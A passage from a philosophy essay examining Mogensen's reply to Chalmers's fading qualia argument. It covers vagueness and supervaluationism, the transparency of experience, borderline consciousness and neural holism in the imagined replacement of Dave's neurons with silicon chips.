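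None of this requires the chip to do less than the neuron does. The identity theorist's dilemma fails against the digital chip, which preserves Dave's behaviour without belonging to the right neural type. Mogensen's reply is designed for that chip. An identity theorist who accepts the reply can grant that Robot is a perfect functional isomorph of Dave and that Robot's states differ in kind from Dave's, and still deny that Robot is conscious.

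### Neither true nor false

We need a theory of vagueness to see how this avoids both fading and sudden disappearance. Mogensen uses supervaluationism as an illustration. Its defenders say that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise that fit how we use it. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither, in which case it falls into a truth-value gap.

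Suppose, for simplicity, that we could acceptably draw the line for brain activity at any whole percentage of neurons from 40 to 60. That gives 21 sharpenings.

| Neurons in the system | Sharpenings on which it has N | Does it have E? | Does it have a dimmer experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Dave) | 21 of 21 | yes | no |
| 55% | 16 of 21 | indeterminate | no |
| 45% | 6 of 21 | indeterminate | no |
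| 0% (Robot) | 0 of 21 | no | no |

Only one sharpening, the one that puts the line at exactly 50 per cent, makes it true that the system with 50 per cent neurons has E and the system with 49 per cent doesn't. That claim is therefore not true, and neither is the same claim about any other pair of neighbours. In that sense, experience doesn't disappear suddenly.

Nothing fades in Chalmers's sense either, because no system has a weaker experience than Dave's. Along the series, it becomes less true that the system has E, if we measure degree of truth by the share of sharpenings on which it does. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe might have the same quality of experience as Dave but a smaller quantity of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen distinguishes his view from Bostrom's, since "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain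 than when one is.

Chalmers allowed for a continuum between Dave and Robot in which the experiences get fainter and fainter but are all definitely there. He didn't consider one in which it becomes less and less true that there is any experience.

Joe still insists that he is having a vivid experience, but no sharpening makes him a conscious subject who is massively wrong about his experience. On each sharpening, he either has E, in which case what he says about it is right, or has no experience, in which case he is in Robot's position, where Chalmers finds error much less troubling. The introspection premise therefore survives, even in the general version that covers subjects with silicon parts.

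Joe may still be wrong to believe that he is *determinately* conscious, but Mogensen sees no reason to worry about this. Chalmers presents the reliability of introspection as an empirical regularity, and no one could have learned how borderline conscious subjects judge themselves, because there are no uncontroversial cases of borderline consciousness. This seems right, although it treats Joe as a case the evidence doesn't cover, much as Block does when he says that Joe's introspection has failed. It improves on Block's reply because the identity theorist doesn't have to say that a definitely conscious person could be so wrong.

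The example is artificial in drawing a sharp line at 60 per cent between systems that definitely have E and systems that don't. Nobody thinks the range of acceptable sharpenings is that exact. But the same difficulty arises with heaps and baldness, so it is a problem for theories of vagueness in general, not for this use of one.

### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Some philosophers reject truth-value gaps. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. If they are right, one particular neuron makes the difference between brain activity and something else, and Dave's vivid experience vanishes when a chip replaces that neuron. Supervaluationists still face part of this problem. In the example above, they count "somewhere in the series, one system has E and the next doesn't" as true because it is true on all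 21 sharpenings, although no particular pair makes it true.

Mogensen answers with another analogy. He imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence to read, it describes the socks as bright yellow. The marks on the paper are the vehicle, and what they represent is the content. The vehicle can fade gradually while the content stays the same, until there is nothing left to carry it.

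He thinks experience could work this way, since experiences also represent things. Dave's experience represents a yellow triangle of cloth on a player's jersey, but the experience is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. As chips replace his neurons, the vehicle of his experience might degrade while the jersey looks just as yellow to him, until at the last step he no longer experiences it.

Joe would not be missing anything obvious in the meantime. When you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you tend to attend to the blue of the sky instead. G. E. Moore noticed this in 1903, and philosophers call it the transparency of experience. Mogensen assumes only a weak version, that we become aware of features of an experience other than what it represents rarely or only with difficulty. If Joe's experience differs from Dave's only in its vehicle, we shouldn't be surprised that he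 doesn't notice the difference.

Chalmers considered something like this, and wrote that if all the distinctions in an experience remained until they vanished together, that would be another version of sudden disappearance. The handwriting analogy accepts that description and is meant to make sudden disappearance plausible. Whether it succeeds depends on why sudden disappearance seemed implausible. Chalmers's main reason was that it would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. That is a strong reason if experience is something more than brain activity, because a law would then have to connect the two, and the jump would be in that law. But the identity theorist doesn't believe in any such law. For her, the number of neurons changes smoothly and at some point the description "brain activity" no longer applies, which is not a jump in anything that physicists measure. She still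 faces Chalmers's other objection, that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary, and an epistemicist has to accept an equally arbitrary cut-off for bronze statues.

The analogy is less convincing for a headache. We can say what Dave's sight of the jersey represents, but some philosophers doubt that the throb of a headache consists entirely in representing something. If it doesn't, the throb might weaken along with its vehicle. Mogensen replies that weak transparency would make even this weakening hard to notice. Many people would find that easier to accept for a subtle feature of a visual experience than for severe pain.

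Sebastián and Martínez, in a 2024 paper that Mogensen discusses, defended sudden disappearance in a different way. They imagined that the vividness of experience, H, obeys the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. If we set the right-hand side to zero, we find that H has a stable positive level of about 0.85 when L is −0.2 and about 0.71 when L is −0.25. Below −0.25 there is no positive level at which H can settle, so it falls to zero. A tiny reduction in L can therefore extinguish an experience that was still fairly vivid. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation of this sort. He adds that H still moves continuously from its old level to zero, so this isn't an exception to Chalmers's claim that magnitudes in nature depend continuously on one another.

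### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

The truth-value gap reply assumes that there can be borderline consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defines this as a condition in which experience is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. An experience with vague contents is different, because the experience itself is definitely present. For example, you can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles.

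Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases of consciousness by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or some systems fall in between. He rejects the first two options as highly counterintuitive. A sharp line would mean, for instance, that one species of toad is just barely conscious while a nearly identical species is not. It would also be hard to reconcile with most naturalistic theories of consciousness, which base it on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through the brain. He notes that even having something worth calling a brain is a matter of degree.

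Some of these considerations help Mogensen less than others. A jellyfish or a snail may be a borderline case because its nervous system does less than ours. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* describes another such possibility, in which information only partially enters a system's central workspace, so it is available to some processes but not others. Joe's workspace operates exactly as Dave's does, so if Joe is a borderline case, it is only because of what he is made of. The animal examples support the claim that consciousness is vague, but someone could accept them all and still think that it is vague only with respect to organization.

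The main objection to borderline consciousness is that we can't conceive of it. If you ask yourself what it would be like to be Joe, you will imagine some experience, perhaps a dim one, so you won't have imagined a borderline case. According to *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), borderline consciousness seems inconceivable only because the objector paradoxically demands to know what a state is definitely like when there isn't definitely anything it is like.

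Even so, many philosophers have the intuition that consciousness must be either present or absent. Mogensen lists Searle, Chalmers and Michael Tye among them. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) mentions that Tye used to hold the opposite view. Comparing the statue with Joe's headache shows why the intuition is attractive. When the statue is half gold, we know everything about it that matters, and whether to call it a bronze is up to us. But when Joe asks for an aspirin, it seems there must be a further fact about whether he is in pain, one we can't settle by deciding how to use a word.

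An identity theorist should resist this. If pain is a pattern of brain activity, then once we know how much of the pattern is neural, there is nothing more to find out about whether Joe is in pain. The feeling that there must be more to find out is hard to lose, but the same feeling makes people doubt that pain is a brain state.

This is why Mogensen calls the assumption that consciousness is sharp "close to question-begging" in this context. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity has good reason to think consciousness has borderline cases. Chalmers doesn't list sharpness as a premise, but step 3 depends on it, because fading and sudden disappearance are the only options if every system in the series either definitely has an experience or definitely has none.

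"Close to" seems the right qualification, because an identity theorist may well find the intuition plausible too, and it would then be some evidence against her theory. But the intuition would also count against almost every mainstream theory of the physical basis of consciousness, since nearly all of them allow borderline cases. Someone who relies on it is no longer arguing from the replacement series, because the intuition would be an objection to the identity theory even if nobody had ever thought of silicon neurons.

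Mogensen does not himself beg the question by assuming that E is N, because he is not trying to prove it. Chalmers's argument is a reductio of his opponent's view, so that opponent may use her whole theory to work out what would happen to Joe.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

So far the surgeons could have been replacing neurons at random. Mogensen also considers what happens if they replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others. Intuitively, Joe would still hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. If so, he would determinately be conscious and determinately lack visual experience. Yet he would go on praising the bright red uniforms, and the fading qualia argument would be as strong as ever.

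To block this, he assumes what he calls neural holism. On this view, the part of the network that encodes the roar of the crowd produces an experience of sound only within a brain-wide pattern that binds sight, sound and everything else together. So replacing the visual neurons can't remove sight and leave hearing intact. Joe has all of E if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything.

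This doesn't imply that people with damage to the visual cortex have no experiences. Their remaining neurons take part in a different brain-wide pattern, one that encodes a scene without visual information. In Joe, the chips still contribute visual information to the pattern.

But holism has the odd consequence that Joe can see red even when every part of him that encodes red is silicon. Suppose his visual neurons make up 30 per cent of the network and only they have been replaced. On the sharpenings used above, a system with 70 per cent neurons definitely has N, so it definitely has E, including the sight of bright red. A defender could compare Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle with a gold nose, which is still a bronze of the whole man, nose included. Still, someone who began by thinking that silicon is the wrong material for experience may be surprised that it is good enough for sight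 as long as there are enough neurons elsewhere.

The main support for neural holism is phenomenal holism, the view that each part of your experience is conscious only because it belongs to your total experience at the time. This would explain why what you see, hear and feel at any moment are all parts of one experience. Neural holism follows from phenomenal holism if each total experience is a brain-wide pattern and the parts of the experience are parts of that pattern. Chalmers has defended phenomenal holism, with some reservations, in work with Tim Bayne. Mogensen argues that if Chalmers keeps this view, he can't use the fading qualia argument against biological theories.

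Chalmers could give up holism. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, which suggests that experience is built from parts that are conscious in their own right. But a person needn't be able to report this activity. If Lamme is right, healthy people may have experiences they can't introspect, which casts doubt on the introspection premise. So the best-known scientific reason for rejecting holism also weakens Chalmers's argument. Mogensen allows that there may be other reasons to reject holism. Geoffrey Lee, for instance, has argued against it without relying on a theory like Lamme's.

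Holism is the less secure of the two assumptions. In the 2024 version of his paper, Mogensen called the need for holism his reply's greatest weakness. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but said he went "back and forth" on whether he could believe in holism. He also holds that Chalmers can reject holism without begging the question, because a biological theory of consciousness doesn't imply it.

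Many identity theorists will have to reject it too. The stock example of C-fibres identifies pain with activity in one kind of cell rather than with a pattern across the whole brain. Someone with such a theory can't say that Joe's pain becomes indeterminate only when enough of his brain is silicon. If surgeons replaced just the cells whose firing she identifies with pain, she would have to say that Joe had no headache while he sincerely complained of one, and she would need another answer to the introspection premise.
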